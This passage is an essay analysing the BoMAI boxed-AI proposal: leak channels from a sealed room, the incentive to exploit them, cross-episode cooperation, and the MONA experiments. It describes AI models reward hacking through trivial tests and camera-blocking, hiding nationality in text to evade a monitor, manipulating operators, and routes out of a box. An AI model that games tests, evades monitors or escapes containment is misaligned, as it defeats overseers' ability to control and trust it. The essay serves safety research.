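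In the discussion under *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, Joe Collman asked Cohen to make clear that the sealing is a requirement of the setup, not an assumption. Shutting the room's one door isn't enough to seal it. The builders also have to find and close every other way out, and Collman added that they should assume BoMAI has already won over the operator. This is the right standard, because BoMAI can only produce text, and nothing in the design stops it from talking the operator into helping.

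### The room from the inside out

The operator sits in a glass box with nothing but his clothes. A near-vacuum surrounds the glass, followed by a concrete box, a second near-vacuum, and another concrete box with a Faraday cage around it, a conducting shell that blocks radio waves. Each layer has an airtight door. The computer is in the inner wall of the inner concrete box, so the operator can see the screen through the glass but can't take the machine apart.

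The operator types by blocking laser beams that shine through the glass from the concrete wall. Cohen first described the room in a forum comment, where he imagined a few dozen beams in a row. He suggested that each key might require blocking two beams, which would give the operator something like an ordinary keyboard. Another beam is the exit button. Blocking it ends the episode, fills the two gaps with air and unlocks the doors.

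Until then, pressure sensors monitor both gaps. If the pressure rises in either, the system erases the computer's memory and blows up the room, including the operator. A cracked pane or a drill coming through from outside would trigger this. Cohen and colleagues say the operator's job would be much less dangerous than a coal miner's or an astronaut's, but that depends on how often the sensors give a false alarm. At one false alarm per 100,000 episodes, a programme of 10,000 episodes would have about a 10% chance of killing somebody.

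One commenter pointed out that a room also needs power, cooling and fresh air, and that any of these could let information out if the equipment were outside. Cohen replied that the power supply is in the inner concrete wall with the computer. He would allow an oxygen tank, and nothing would cool the room "except maybe some ice on the floor". A resting person gives off about 100 watts, which melts roughly a kilogram of ice per hour, so a bucket or two would last a working day without a cooling pipe through the walls.

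### Three assumptions and a limit of X bits

Cohen and colleagues make three physical assumptions:

1. Information can cross space only through matter waves (sound and other vibrations), packets of matter, light or gravitational waves.
2. The operator can't start a nuclear reaction using only his body and clothes.
3. He can't control his emission of any particles with mass that pass through glass.

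The second assumption limits how much energy the operator can release. A person working at 100 watts for eight hours puts out about 3 million joules, and engineers can design a wall to withstand that much. Nuclear reactions release millions of times more energy per kilogram than chemical ones, so an operator who could start a nuclear reaction might overwhelm any wall.

From these assumptions, Cohen and colleagues argue that a suitable room can stop the operator from sending more than $X$ bits of information to the outside world in an episode. The main text makes a stronger claim, that information cannot leave while the door is closed. The 2021 journal version keeps both claims. Cohen and colleagues describe $X$ as a threshold that the designers can set, but they don't choose a value for it.

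A standard result from Claude Shannon's theory of communication, which the appendix doesn't use, shows why it is hard to make $X$ exactly zero. If a signal uses a band of frequencies $B$ for a time $T$, and has average power $S$ against evenly spread noise of power $N$, the number of bits that it can reliably carry is at most about

$$B\,T\,\log_2\!\left(1+\frac{S}{N}\right)$$

With a band of 1,000 cycles per second and an episode of eight hours, or 28,800 seconds, the noise has to be about four million times as powerful as the signal to keep the total below 10 bits. More noise or a weaker signal lowers the total further, but it reaches zero only if no signal gets through.

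### Why vibration is the hardest route

Sound barely travels through a near-vacuum, but on Earth the glass box needs at least one solid support that crosses the gaps. That support will carry vibrations from the operator's voice and footsteps, along with some of his body heat. Cohen and colleagues consider this the greatest difficulty.

The support only has to deal with a finite band of frequencies, because very slow vibrations can't carry much information before the episode ends and the operator doesn't have the energy to produce very fast ones. The part next to the glass weakens every vibration in the band, and the part next to the inner concrete box adds enough random vibration to mask whatever is left. The same approach is also meant to handle signals sent as a few isolated pulses or a carefully measured amount of heat.

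To weaken the vibrations, Cohen and colleagues suggest detecting the sound at one point along the support and producing an opposite wave further on to cancel it. This could work perfectly in a support with no thickness, but in a real one the vibration varies across the width, so a single cancelling wave won't match it everywhere. They would therefore alternate the cancellation with long, narrow sections that even out the vibration across the support. If each round removed 90% of the energy, six rounds would leave a millionth of it. They call this an interesting engineering problem and say they don't aim to solve it rigorously.

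Their conclusion covers only information about what the operator does. The computer could also leak information, and it sits in the inner concrete box, on the far side of the noise that hides the operator's movements. On the forum, Cohen relied on the second vacuum and the Faraday cage to block any sound and light from the computer, and proposed capping its power draw. But the inner concrete box also has to rest on something, so the support across the second gap would need the same treatment as the support across the first.

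Another commenter suggested adding a cryptographic box, so that text would be the AI's only output. This might reduce what an observer could learn from the hardware. It wouldn't affect what the operator could pass on, since he has to be able to read the text.

### Matter, particles and gravity

Cohen and colleagues call the remaining routes through the walls esoteric. An object can't leave the glass box without making a hole, which would let air into the gap and set off the explosives. The third assumption rules out particles the operator might emit through the glass. He could still affect particles already passing through the room, such as neutrinos and muons, by standing in their way.

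A sensitive enough neutrino detector could in theory reveal where the operator was standing, because a body blocks slightly more neutrinos than air does. But a typical person blocks only about one neutrino every few years, according to Randall Munroe's popular science book *What If?*, which Cohen and colleagues cite. At one every three years, an operator would block roughly one neutrino per 3,300 eight-hour episodes.

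Muons are easier to block. Cohen and colleagues suggest either covering the outer wall with lead or assuming that nobody will set up muon detectors around the room. A typical cosmic-ray muon can get through about three metres of lead, so the covering would be a lot of work. The assumption takes less work, but it relies on a guess about what people outside will do, while the rest of the appendix relies mostly on physics.

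The BoMAI paper dismisses gravitational waves because those from a person's movements are far too weak to detect with any known materials. A detector would have to be unreasonably cold and long, but waves from a nearby source weaken along its length faster than the extra length helps. The paper adds that there would hardly be time to build one before the episode ended.

### Slow magnetic fields

The Faraday cage has a limitation that the appendix doesn't mention. A changing magnetic field drives currents in a metal shell, and these currents oppose the change, but the effect is weak if the field changes slowly. Engineers describe this with the *skin depth*, the thickness of metal over which the field falls to about 37% of its original strength. For a given metal and a field changing at frequency $f$, the skin depth satisfies

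$$\delta \propto \frac{1}{\sqrt{f}}$$

The skin depth of copper is about 0.065 millimetres at a million cycles per second and 6.5 centimetres at one cycle per second. A cage made from a one-millimetre copper sheet would stop nearly all of a radio signal at the higher frequency but would barely weaken a magnetic field that changed once per second.

Cohen and colleagues say that the cage blocks electromagnetic radiation "at the relevant frequencies". A slow magnetic field close to its source isn't radiation in the usual sense, and it isn't on their list of ways for information to travel unless "light" covers every electromagnetic effect. They argue that slow vibrations can't carry much information in one episode, and the same argument helps a little with slow fields. But by Shannon's formula, a field as strong as the noise could still carry up to 288 bits in eight hours using only frequencies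 below 0.01 cycles per second.

The computer is a more likely source of magnetic fields than the operator, who has very little to make one with. The designers could probably deal with this by adding random magnetic noise and a shell of highly magnetic alloy, which diverts slowly changing fields. The omission casts more doubt on the list than on the walls, because magnetic fields are well understood. The term "gravitational waves", read strictly, also leaves out the ordinary gravitational pull of the operator's body, which changes very slightly as he moves.

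### Out and back

A leak doesn't automatically give BoMAI a motive to use it. A signal has to get out, something outside has to respond, and the effect of that response has to come back and raise BoMAI's reward before the episode ends:

$$\text{actions}_i \to \text{room}_i \to \text{outside world} \to \text{room}_i \to \text{remaining rewards}_i$$

If any of these arrows is missing, BoMAI gains nothing by using the leak, however much the signal changes the outside world. This assumes that BoMAI counts the reward the operator enters. If it planned with the record model, tampering could still benefit it after the episode ended.

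In the earlier example of the leaky room, a successful message was worth 14 units of extra reward. More generally, suppose an episode has $m$ steps, honest work earns $r$ per step, and a signal has probability $q$ of fixing the reward at 1 after step $k$. If the attempt costs $c$ in lost reward, BoMAI expects to gain

$$q\,(m-k)(1-r) - c$$

With $m = 100$ and $r = 0.8$, the first term is $14q$ if the effect comes back after step 30, $q$ if it comes back after step 95, and zero if it comes back after the last step.

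The outside world runs on clock time, however, and BoMAI has some control over how long a step lasts. It could give the operator a very long answer that takes him an hour to read, while a response from outside was on its way. The episode's time limit therefore determines how long the outside world has to respond. If no useful response could arrive within four hours, a four-hour limit would remove the incentive even in a leaky room. It would be difficult to guarantee that no such response could arrive in time, since a computer outside could react in less than a second.

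The number of bits also affects what BoMAI could do with a leak. With 10 bits it could choose between 1,024 signals, which might be enough to trigger something that people outside had already prepared, but not to explain a plan. At 10 bits per episode, the 4,755-bit text from the comparison with Armstrong and O'Rourke's oracle would take 476 episodes to send. A patient agent might do this, but BoMAI would have no reason to send even the first part, because any benefit would come in a later episode. A low limit therefore works much better with myopia than without it. It offers less protection if somebody outside is already listening and wants to help.

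The appendix limits only outgoing information. Its argument about the operator's energy doesn't apply to incoming information, because people outside can draw on far more energy, including from power stations. The vacuums, concrete and cage would still block much of what was sent in, and the explosives would deter anyone from breaking through. BoMAI would need information to pass both ways to benefit from affecting the outside world, so a proof that nothing useful could get back in would give the designers a second safeguard.

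A leak in one direction can still do harm. Suppose the operator asks for a pesticide, BoMAI responds with a formula for a poison, and somebody outside intercepts the text. BoMAI wrote the formula to please the operator and gained nothing from the theft, but the thief now has the formula. If it could leave only through the door, the operator might have destroyed his notes first. An inward leak can also cause trouble. A siren outside might frighten the operator into giving low scores, which would reduce BoMAI's reward, but BoMAI couldn't do anything about the siren.

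### What a leak does to the safety proof

The Eventual Benignity theorem doesn't allow a leak of $X$ bits. If even a faint signal leaves the room and affects the reward when it returns, the true world-model $\mu$ isn't benign, and the Space Requirements Assumption is false.

Cohen and colleagues prove that BoMAI is eventually safe if no effect comes back. This condition may seem too strict, since no real room is perfectly isolated and a very faint effect would hardly be worth exploiting. A version of the theorem that tolerated small effects would be more useful, but they don't prove one. They do show, separately, that designers could keep the number of outgoing bits low.

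The memory penalty would still favor a model that treats the outside world as frozen at first, because that model would be smaller than one that includes the leak and would predict almost as well. But this advantage could disappear as BoMAI keeps learning. Suppose the leak model needs 20 extra memory cells and $\beta = 0.5$, so it starts with a 20-bit handicap. If it predicts ordinary episodes slightly better, gaining an average of 0.001 bits of evidence per episode, it catches up after about 20,000 episodes. BoMAI could then plan with a model in which the outside world can affect the current episode's reward. The danger would depend on how much reward the leak could bring, so the designers would need an estimate of that reward as well as a value for $X$.

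### Unknown physics

In the forum discussion, Cohen considered whether information might travel in some undiscovered way. If people discovered it, they could shut BoMAI down or change the room. If only BoMAI discovered it, he thought the signals would do little harm, because people outside wouldn't know how to detect them.

A critic called the room "pretty thorough from an engineering standpoint" but would not trust it to hold a superintelligent AI. The critic argued that an unknown channel doesn't need a human listener, because it might move matter directly or connect with another channel. Cohen admitted that the critic was right and that his afterthought had been hasty. He still considered it unlikely that such channels exist, and quite unlikely that an isolated person or computer could use one.

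The critic also objected to the whole approach, arguing that trying to outsmart a superintelligent AI is a bad idea and that an AI isn't safe unless it would be safe with any amount of power. Cohen replied that he would feel fine relying on a proof that escape was physically impossible, and that this didn't feel to him like trying to outsmart an AI. The critic answered that a proof can only show that something is impossible under some model of physics, and that a superintelligent AI would probably understand physics better than we do. The critic's example was that the AI could get out using an Alcubierre drive, a hypothetical way of travelling faster than light, if such drives turned out to be possible.

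Cohen then restated his claim as a probability. He thought it extremely likely that information could travel only in the ways he had listed if the person or computer involved had limited energy and power. He added that a proof based on that premise would still be useful, even though the premise could be wrong. I think he is right, since engineers routinely rely on conditional proofs. But his estimate covers the laws of physics, not mistakes in applying them, such as the slow magnetic field or a badly fitted door.

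The way BoMAI learns somewhat weakens the unknown-physics objection. Since the mentor does all the exploring, BoMAI would try an undiscovered channel only if its planning model predicted more reward from doing so. It would first have to work out new physics from an operator's typed replies and find a way for the effect to return to the room before the episode ends. That would be hard, though Cohen and colleagues expect BoMAI to draw conclusions from its observations that no person would.

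### The operator as a safety valve

The critic concluded that BoMAI's box didn't have to be perfect. The critic argued that a box doesn't need to be secure if the AI inside doesn't want to get out, and that this was true of BoMAI as long as BoMAI found it easier to hack the operator than to leave the box. The critic added that an AI that can't get out doesn't need to be safe, although it won't be very useful either.

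BoMAI has no use for the outside world largely because of the room, so the dilemma is mistaken in separating what BoMAI wants from what the room allows. Cohen argues that BoMAI is safe because it has no instrumental goals outside the room, whoever is in it. But BoMAI lacks such goals only while the room is secure. If a leak lets it gain reward through the outside world, it acquires the kind of goal that the design is meant to remove.

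The critic has a point about imperfect boxes. BoMAI has more to gain from a leak when its operator is hard to manipulate, because it can already get nearly full reward from an operator who is easy to manipulate. The table uses the formula above and assumes that the effect returns after step 30 of 100 and that an attempt reduces reward by 0.5.

| Situation | Reward per step without the leak | Gain before costs | Probability of success needed |
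|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Operator easily manipulated | 0.99 | $0.7q$ | 71% |
| Strict operator, BoMAI good at the task | 0.80 | $14q$ | 3.6% |
| Strict operator, BoMAI bad at the task | 0.20 | $56q$ | 0.9% |

The plan to let operators learn from BoMAI's mistakes can give BoMAI more to gain from a leak. As operators get better at spotting faulty answers, BoMAI earns less reward by offering them, and its honest work may not improve enough to make up for the loss. The walls therefore need to be most secure when the operators are strict and the problems are hard, which is also when people would most want to use BoMAI.

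The operators could weaken BoMAI's incentive to attempt a leak by changing how they score. If they gave ordinary work between 0.9 and 1, and BoMAI averaged 0.95, the leak in the table would gain it only $3.5q$ in reward, before subtracting any reward lost by making the attempt. BoMAI would also have more to lose from any attempt that made the operator leave. But good and bad answers would get similar scores, so a careless operator's errors could easily hide the difference.

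## Do incentives stay confined when many episodes follow one another?

The conditions at the start of each episode depend partly on earlier episodes, because the operator learns from them. He leaves the room, sees how BoMAI's last answer turned out, and comes back with different expectations. If he has learned to score strictly, he will probably still score strictly next week. The designers want this, because they are counting on operators to learn from BoMAI's mistakes.

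BoMAI can learn about this link too. A world-model that left out what happens between episodes would make poor predictions about the returning operator and lose weight. Cohen and colleagues therefore let each model use unlimited memory between episodes, since the room's next state can depend on its last one in arbitrarily complex ways.

Knowing about the link gives BoMAI no motive to use it. In the earlier investment advice example, the grateful operator gives higher rewards in a later episode, but BoMAI counts only the current episode's rewards.

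### Episode 117

In the discussion under *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, a commenter asked whether the episodes would stay isolated if BoMAI reasoned about copies of itself. The commenter wondered what BoMAI would do after a low reward early in episode 117. It might try to have that episode run many more times, mostly with better rewards, or it might notice that episodes 116 and 118 run the same algorithm and exchange favours with them without communicating. The commenter feared that such exchanges would lead to long-term goals.

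Suppose BoMAI can use its last few steps to cheer the operator up, which lowers its reward in this episode by 1 unit and raises its reward in the next by 3. Whether this trade makes sense depends on how BoMAI evaluates its choices.

An agent that follows *causal decision theory* counts only what its choice would cause. In episode 117, cheering the operator up would lose the agent 1 unit, and the 3 units gained would go to episode 118, which the agent ignores. Episode 116 is over, so the agent can't affect whether that episode left it a cheerful operator. It therefore doesn't cheer the operator up, and the same reasoning applies in every other episode.

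*Updateless decision theory*, first proposed by Wei Dai, has the agent choose a policy as if it had not yet observed anything. The agent counts all the consequences of having that policy, including what its copies do. If the policy is to cheer operators up, episode 116 did so too, and each episode gives up 1 unit and receives 3, a net gain of 2 even for an agent that cares about only a single episode. A long chain of such episodes would behave much like a non-myopic agent.

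Cohen replied that BoMAI is a causal decision theorist. Dai pointed out that it chooses a policy at the start of the episode, which sounds updateless. Cohen accepted the term but not its implication, because BoMAI assumes that its choice of policy affects the world only through its actions, so planning everything at the start gives the same result as planning step by step. Its world-models take a history and an action as input, so they cannot represent the idea that choosing a policy now makes it the case that BoMAI followed the same policy in episode 116.

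Another commenter worried that an agent that uses causal decision theory may want to replace itself, because it can foresee situations in which an agent with a different decision theory would do better. Dai answered that BoMAI would need the operator to build the replacement, and he would have to leave the room to do it, which would end the episode. BoMAI could perhaps create the replacement inside the operator's mind, but if it had that much control over him, it could just make him enter full reward. Cohen agreed with Dai.

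### Running the same episode again

Cohen's first answer to the worry about repeats was that episode 117 is just one stretch of a world-model's input (actions) and output (observations and rewards). The episode doesn't happen twice in any of these models.

The commenter then restated the problem, supposing that BoMAI cares only about the "current execution" of episode 117 but can't tell which execution that is. If it writes something that leads people to rerun the episode with high rewards, the current execution is more likely to be one of the well-rewarded ones.

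For example, suppose a strict operator will give a total of 40 whatever BoMAI does. BoMAI persuades him to go out afterwards and arrange 99 reruns, each with a total of 100. If its world-model treats its reward as that of a randomly chosen execution, the expected total is

$$\frac{40 + 99 \times 100}{100} = 99.4$$

Cohen conceded that one could construct such a world-model. But he noted that the operator would have to leave the room to arrange the reruns, so the model has the same form as the record model, in which reward depends on what later happens to the computer's memory. The published design relies on the memory penalty to deal with both models, so its protection depends on the Space Requirements Assumption.

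He also said that BoMAI would rule the model out if two executions ever received different rewards or observations. This is less reassuring if they differ because the plan worked. The original execution would get 40, an outcome the model gave a 1% probability, so the model would lose weight. But each rerun would get 100, as the model predicted, so the model would gain weight.

Running harmless copies, such as the instances of BoMAI that might share one mentor, would be a safer test. If two of them started with the same history and met different operators, their rewards would soon differ, and each could learn that its reward isn't drawn at random from the group's rewards. The test wouldn't rule out some variants, such as a model in which only reruns of a completed episode count.

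### What selection did to myopic learners

An agent can also invest in the future without reasoning about it, if some process keeps the agents that do well over a long period and discards the rest. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) tested whether this happens to learners that are supposed to be myopic. Auto-induced distributional shift occurs when a learner changes the data it will later receive, as a news recommender does when it changes what its readers like.

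Their main test is a prisoner's dilemma in which the learner plays against its own previous move, which it can't observe. Its reward at each step is as follows:

| Previous move | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---:|---:|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always adds 0.5 to the present reward and subtracts 1 from the next. A learner that maximizes only the present reward should therefore defect every time, and it passes the test if it does. Always cooperating averages 0 per step, while always defecting averages −0.5.

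Ordinary myopic learners almost always passed. Krueger and colleagues then added *population-based training*, which trains many learners at once. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst-scoring 20% with copies of the best-scoring 20% and randomly adjusts settings such as the learning rate. The reward was unchanged and each learner was still fully myopic, but large populations often learned to cooperate. Larger populations and shorter intervals made this more likely. The same pattern appeared in a separate test, where a learner could make later predictions easier by making a worse one now.

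Krueger and colleagues propose two explanations. The first is that the outer process evaluates learners over a longer period than the learners optimise over. They support this with an experiment that replaced population-based training with an outer learner that maximised the total reward of each interval. Cooperation appeared only when intervals were longer than one step.

The other explanation is that cooperation correlates with good rewards. A learner that is cooperating now probably cooperated a moment ago, so cooperation tends to coincide with good rewards that the current move didn't cause. To isolate this effect, Krueger and colleagues used Q-learning with no outer process. Q-learning estimates the value of each move from the rewards that followed it. The learner mostly cooperated in 10 of 30 runs. This required a favourable start, with an invented memory of a bad result from defecting.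 Without such a start, the learner always came to defect.

Their remedy, *context swapping*, moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step. If a learner cooperates, it improves the next reward of whichever learner takes its place, so it gains no advantage over its rivals. This reduced cooperation to nearly the level of ordinary learners, although with 10 learners and intervals of one step it still occurred up to 20% of the time.

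In Krueger and colleagues' simulated news recommender, population-based training raised accuracy faster but also made readers' interests change faster and further. Context swapping did little to reduce that change. They think context swapping is unsuitable when the copies of the environment become different from one another, because the best behaviour may then differ between copies.

These systems were tiny. In the prisoner's dilemma, a learner's whole policy was a single adjustable number. The experiments show that a myopic objective doesn't guarantee myopic behaviour, but they can't show how often larger systems would behave non-myopically.

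### Does anything select across BoMAI's episodes?

BoMAI calculates a new policy for each episode rather than keeping one because it earned reward in the past. If, according to its world-model, cooperating with the next episode would reduce the current episode's reward even slightly, BoMAI won't do it, even if cooperating would have worked well over the long run.

The correlation problem shouldn't arise either. Krueger and colleagues' Q-learner couldn't observe its previous move, so it wrongly credited that move's effects to its current one. BoMAI's world-models receive the complete history, so an accurate model attributes the operator's good mood to what happened in episode 116, whatever BoMAI does in episode 117.

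However, BoMAI does select world-models, and it judges them on their predictions over all past episodes. Dai's prize-winning worry about simulated aliens concerns this selection. To predict the operator, a world-model might simulate an intelligent civilisation that works out that somebody is using its predictions. The aliens could predict accurately for many episodes so that BoMAI gives their world-model more weight, then make a false prediction that leads BoMAI to write something that hacks the operator's mind. The aliens' plan would span many episodes even though BoMAI was still maximising the reward of only one.

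Cohen replied that such a model has to do all the computation of an ordinary predictor and also simulate the aliens who decide to use it, so it should be slower and get less weight than the plain predictor under a prior that favoured speed. Dai answered that it might still have a shorter description, because specifying a world in which clever aliens evolve may take less code than specifying the clever prediction method they would invent. Cohen also noted that BoMAI plans with only the most probable model, so it doesn't combine the weights of several alien-run models. At one point he estimated a chance of about one in five that such models would dominate his original prior, and he conceded the point because that was far too high.

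That exchange concerned the old prior. The new one penalises memory used during an episode, and a simulated alien civilisation would need a lot of memory to keep thinking while the operator typed. But the aliens could plan between episodes, when memory use isn't penalised, and carry only a short list of instructions into the episode. As in Christiano's argument about trial and error, such betrayals would have to stop eventually, but one could be disastrous before then.

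### People as the outer process

BoMAI's designers may themselves act as an outer process. They plan to correct failures by trial, keeping versions that seem to work and changing the others. They judge each version by its results over many episodes, including what happened after operators left the room.

Selection by the designers can't make BoMAI plan beyond the end of an episode, but it can change any behavior the objective leaves open. Suppose the designers try several rules for choosing between equally rewarding answers and keep the one whose operators come back happiest. They have then selected for an effect on later episodes, even though BoMAI never considers that effect. They might also try different episode lengths and keep the one that produces the best work. That could restore long-term planning directly, since an episode can be as long as they like.

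Human selection is much weaker than population-based training. Choosing the best of 20 versions provides at most $\log_2 20 \approx 4.3$ bits of information, so ten rounds provide at most about 43. That is far too little to specify an elaborate scheme, but a tendency to flatter people or make them dependent might need only a few bits. In Krueger and colleagues' test, selection only had to set one number.

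Context swapping suggests that, as a precaution, the designers could rotate operators among competing versions. If one version left its operator unusually generous, a rival would then get the benefit. This would work less well if every version had the same effect on people, or if operators influenced each other outside the room.

Even without selection, an advantage can build up by accident. In episode 117, BoMAI might lead the operator to trust it too much because this raises the scores he gives that day. If he still trusts it too much when he returns, BoMAI can use that trust in episode 118 and perhaps increase it further. BoMAI never does this to benefit a later episode, but after fifty episodes the operator may be far easier to manipulate than when he started. Replacing operators regularly would limit the effect.

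### MONA

The nearest experimental test of BoMAI's myopia comes from Google DeepMind. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, present a way of training agents called Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. The agent learns to maximise the reward for its next action only, but that reward includes an overseer's opinion of how useful the action will be later:

$$\pi(s_i) = \operatorname*{argmax}_{\pi}\big[\,r^I(s_i,\pi(s_i)) + r^A(s_i,\pi(s_i))\,\big]$$

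Here $s_i$ is the situation at step $i$, $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the approval. An ordinary reinforcement learner would also count the rewards from all later steps. A MONA agent can still take actions that bring benefits later, but only if the overseer can see in advance why those actions are a good idea.

BoMAI's operator does something similar when he scores a research proposal before anyone has tried it. The main difference is that MONA is myopic about each step, while BoMAI plans across all $m$ timesteps of an episode, so one episode of BoMAI corresponds to one step of MONA.

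Farquhar and colleagues wanted to prevent *multi-step reward hacking*, in which an agent earns high reward through a combination of steps that its designers would not want. They compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings, using the same rewards for both methods. Two settings used the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash.

In one experiment by Farquhar and colleagues, the model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code that had to pass them. It received a small reward for valid and correct tests, but nothing for thoroughness. With ordinary training, it learned to write tests that were correct but trivial to pass, followed by code that didn't solve the problem. Its measured reward was high, but it did badly on a separate set of good tests. The model trained with MONA earned less measured reward but did better on the separate tests. The researchers ran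 each method ten times.

In another experiment, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then decided whether to lend, using only the rewritten text. Farquhar and colleagues constructed the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The ordinarily trained model hardly ever triggered the monitor, but it made better decisions than it could have without knowing the nationality. It had learned to hide the nationality in the tone of its rewrite. In one pair of applications that differed only in nationality, it described the Welsh woman's finances favourably and the English woman's with suspicion. When the researchers changed the nationality labels, its performance fell sharply. The MONA model's performance did not fall sharply, and was about as good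 as is possible without using nationality.

In the last setting, Camera Dropbox, an agent on a small grid gets a reward of 1 for pushing a box into a hole and loses 0.01 per step. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. An agent that first blocks the camera with one box can push both boxes in and get the reward twice, which increases its total if it takes fewer than 100 extra steps. The MONA agent pushed in one box, as intended, while agents that planned further ahead learned to block the camera. When Farquhar and colleagues added noise to the approval, the agent had to plan further ahead to do the task well, but even with a lot of noise, some planning horizons gave good performance without hacking.

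They also built a fourth setting, a series of auctions in which two agents could collude. They learned little about MONA from it, because ordinary training didn't produce stable collusion either.

### When approval depends on results

In a further loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues based the approval on results. They gave each summary to a fixed copy of the decision-making model and used the quality of its decision as the approval. The hacking came back, and the agent again hid the nationality in the summary's tone because this helped the fixed copy decide correctly.

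They conclude that approval should depend on whether a plan looks good to the overseer, not on the results of carrying it out. If the overseer waited for the real outcome and based approval on it, MONA would become ordinary reinforcement learning. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) studies the cases in between, where approval depends partly on outcomes. It reproduces the published contrast between MONA and ordinary training for a neural network in the Camera Dropbox setting, and adds several ways of learning the approval signal to begin mapping how much outcome-dependence MONA can tolerate.

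This matters for BoMAI because its operators learn from results. Suppose they notice that their laboratory gets more funding after BoMAI writes proposals in a certain style, and they start giving that style higher scores. BoMAI will then write whatever brings in funding, although it never plans for funding. The operators supply the foresight, so they can at least understand what they are rewarding. But if the funders are easily fooled, the operators may unknowingly train BoMAI to fool them.

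### The half that MONA leaves out

MONA tests the myopic half of BoMAI's design but has no equivalent of the sealed room. Its agent has no incentive to prepare for later rewards, but it can still gain from a harmful action within a single step. Farquhar and colleagues therefore advise designers to keep each step too small for the agent to have an unacceptably dangerous effect, though they admit they are uncertain how small that would be for a strongly superhuman system. BoMAI's episodes are much longer than this advice would allow, so its safety depends on the room.

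BoMAI also calculates its myopic policy, whereas MONA trains a neural network, which may acquire aims that its training didn't reward. Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA removes the incentive for multi-step hacking but doesn't guarantee that the agent won't do it. They give a small decision problem in which an agent that looks one step ahead earns a total of 91 and one that looks two steps ahead earns −91, so a shorter horizon doesn't always mean less long-term reward. A myopic agent could likewise take the first step of a hack by chance and then find the rest within reach. They consider such accidental hacking much less dangerous than a deliberate search for hacks.

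The MONA paper doesn't recommend the method for current systems, because an agent that learns only plans its overseer finds sensible will miss good plans that the overseer can't understand. The paper's example is move 37 in the Go program AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol, which looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. BoMAI could find such a move if its benefit appeared before the episode ended. Otherwise, the operator would have to recognise the move's merit before leaving the room.
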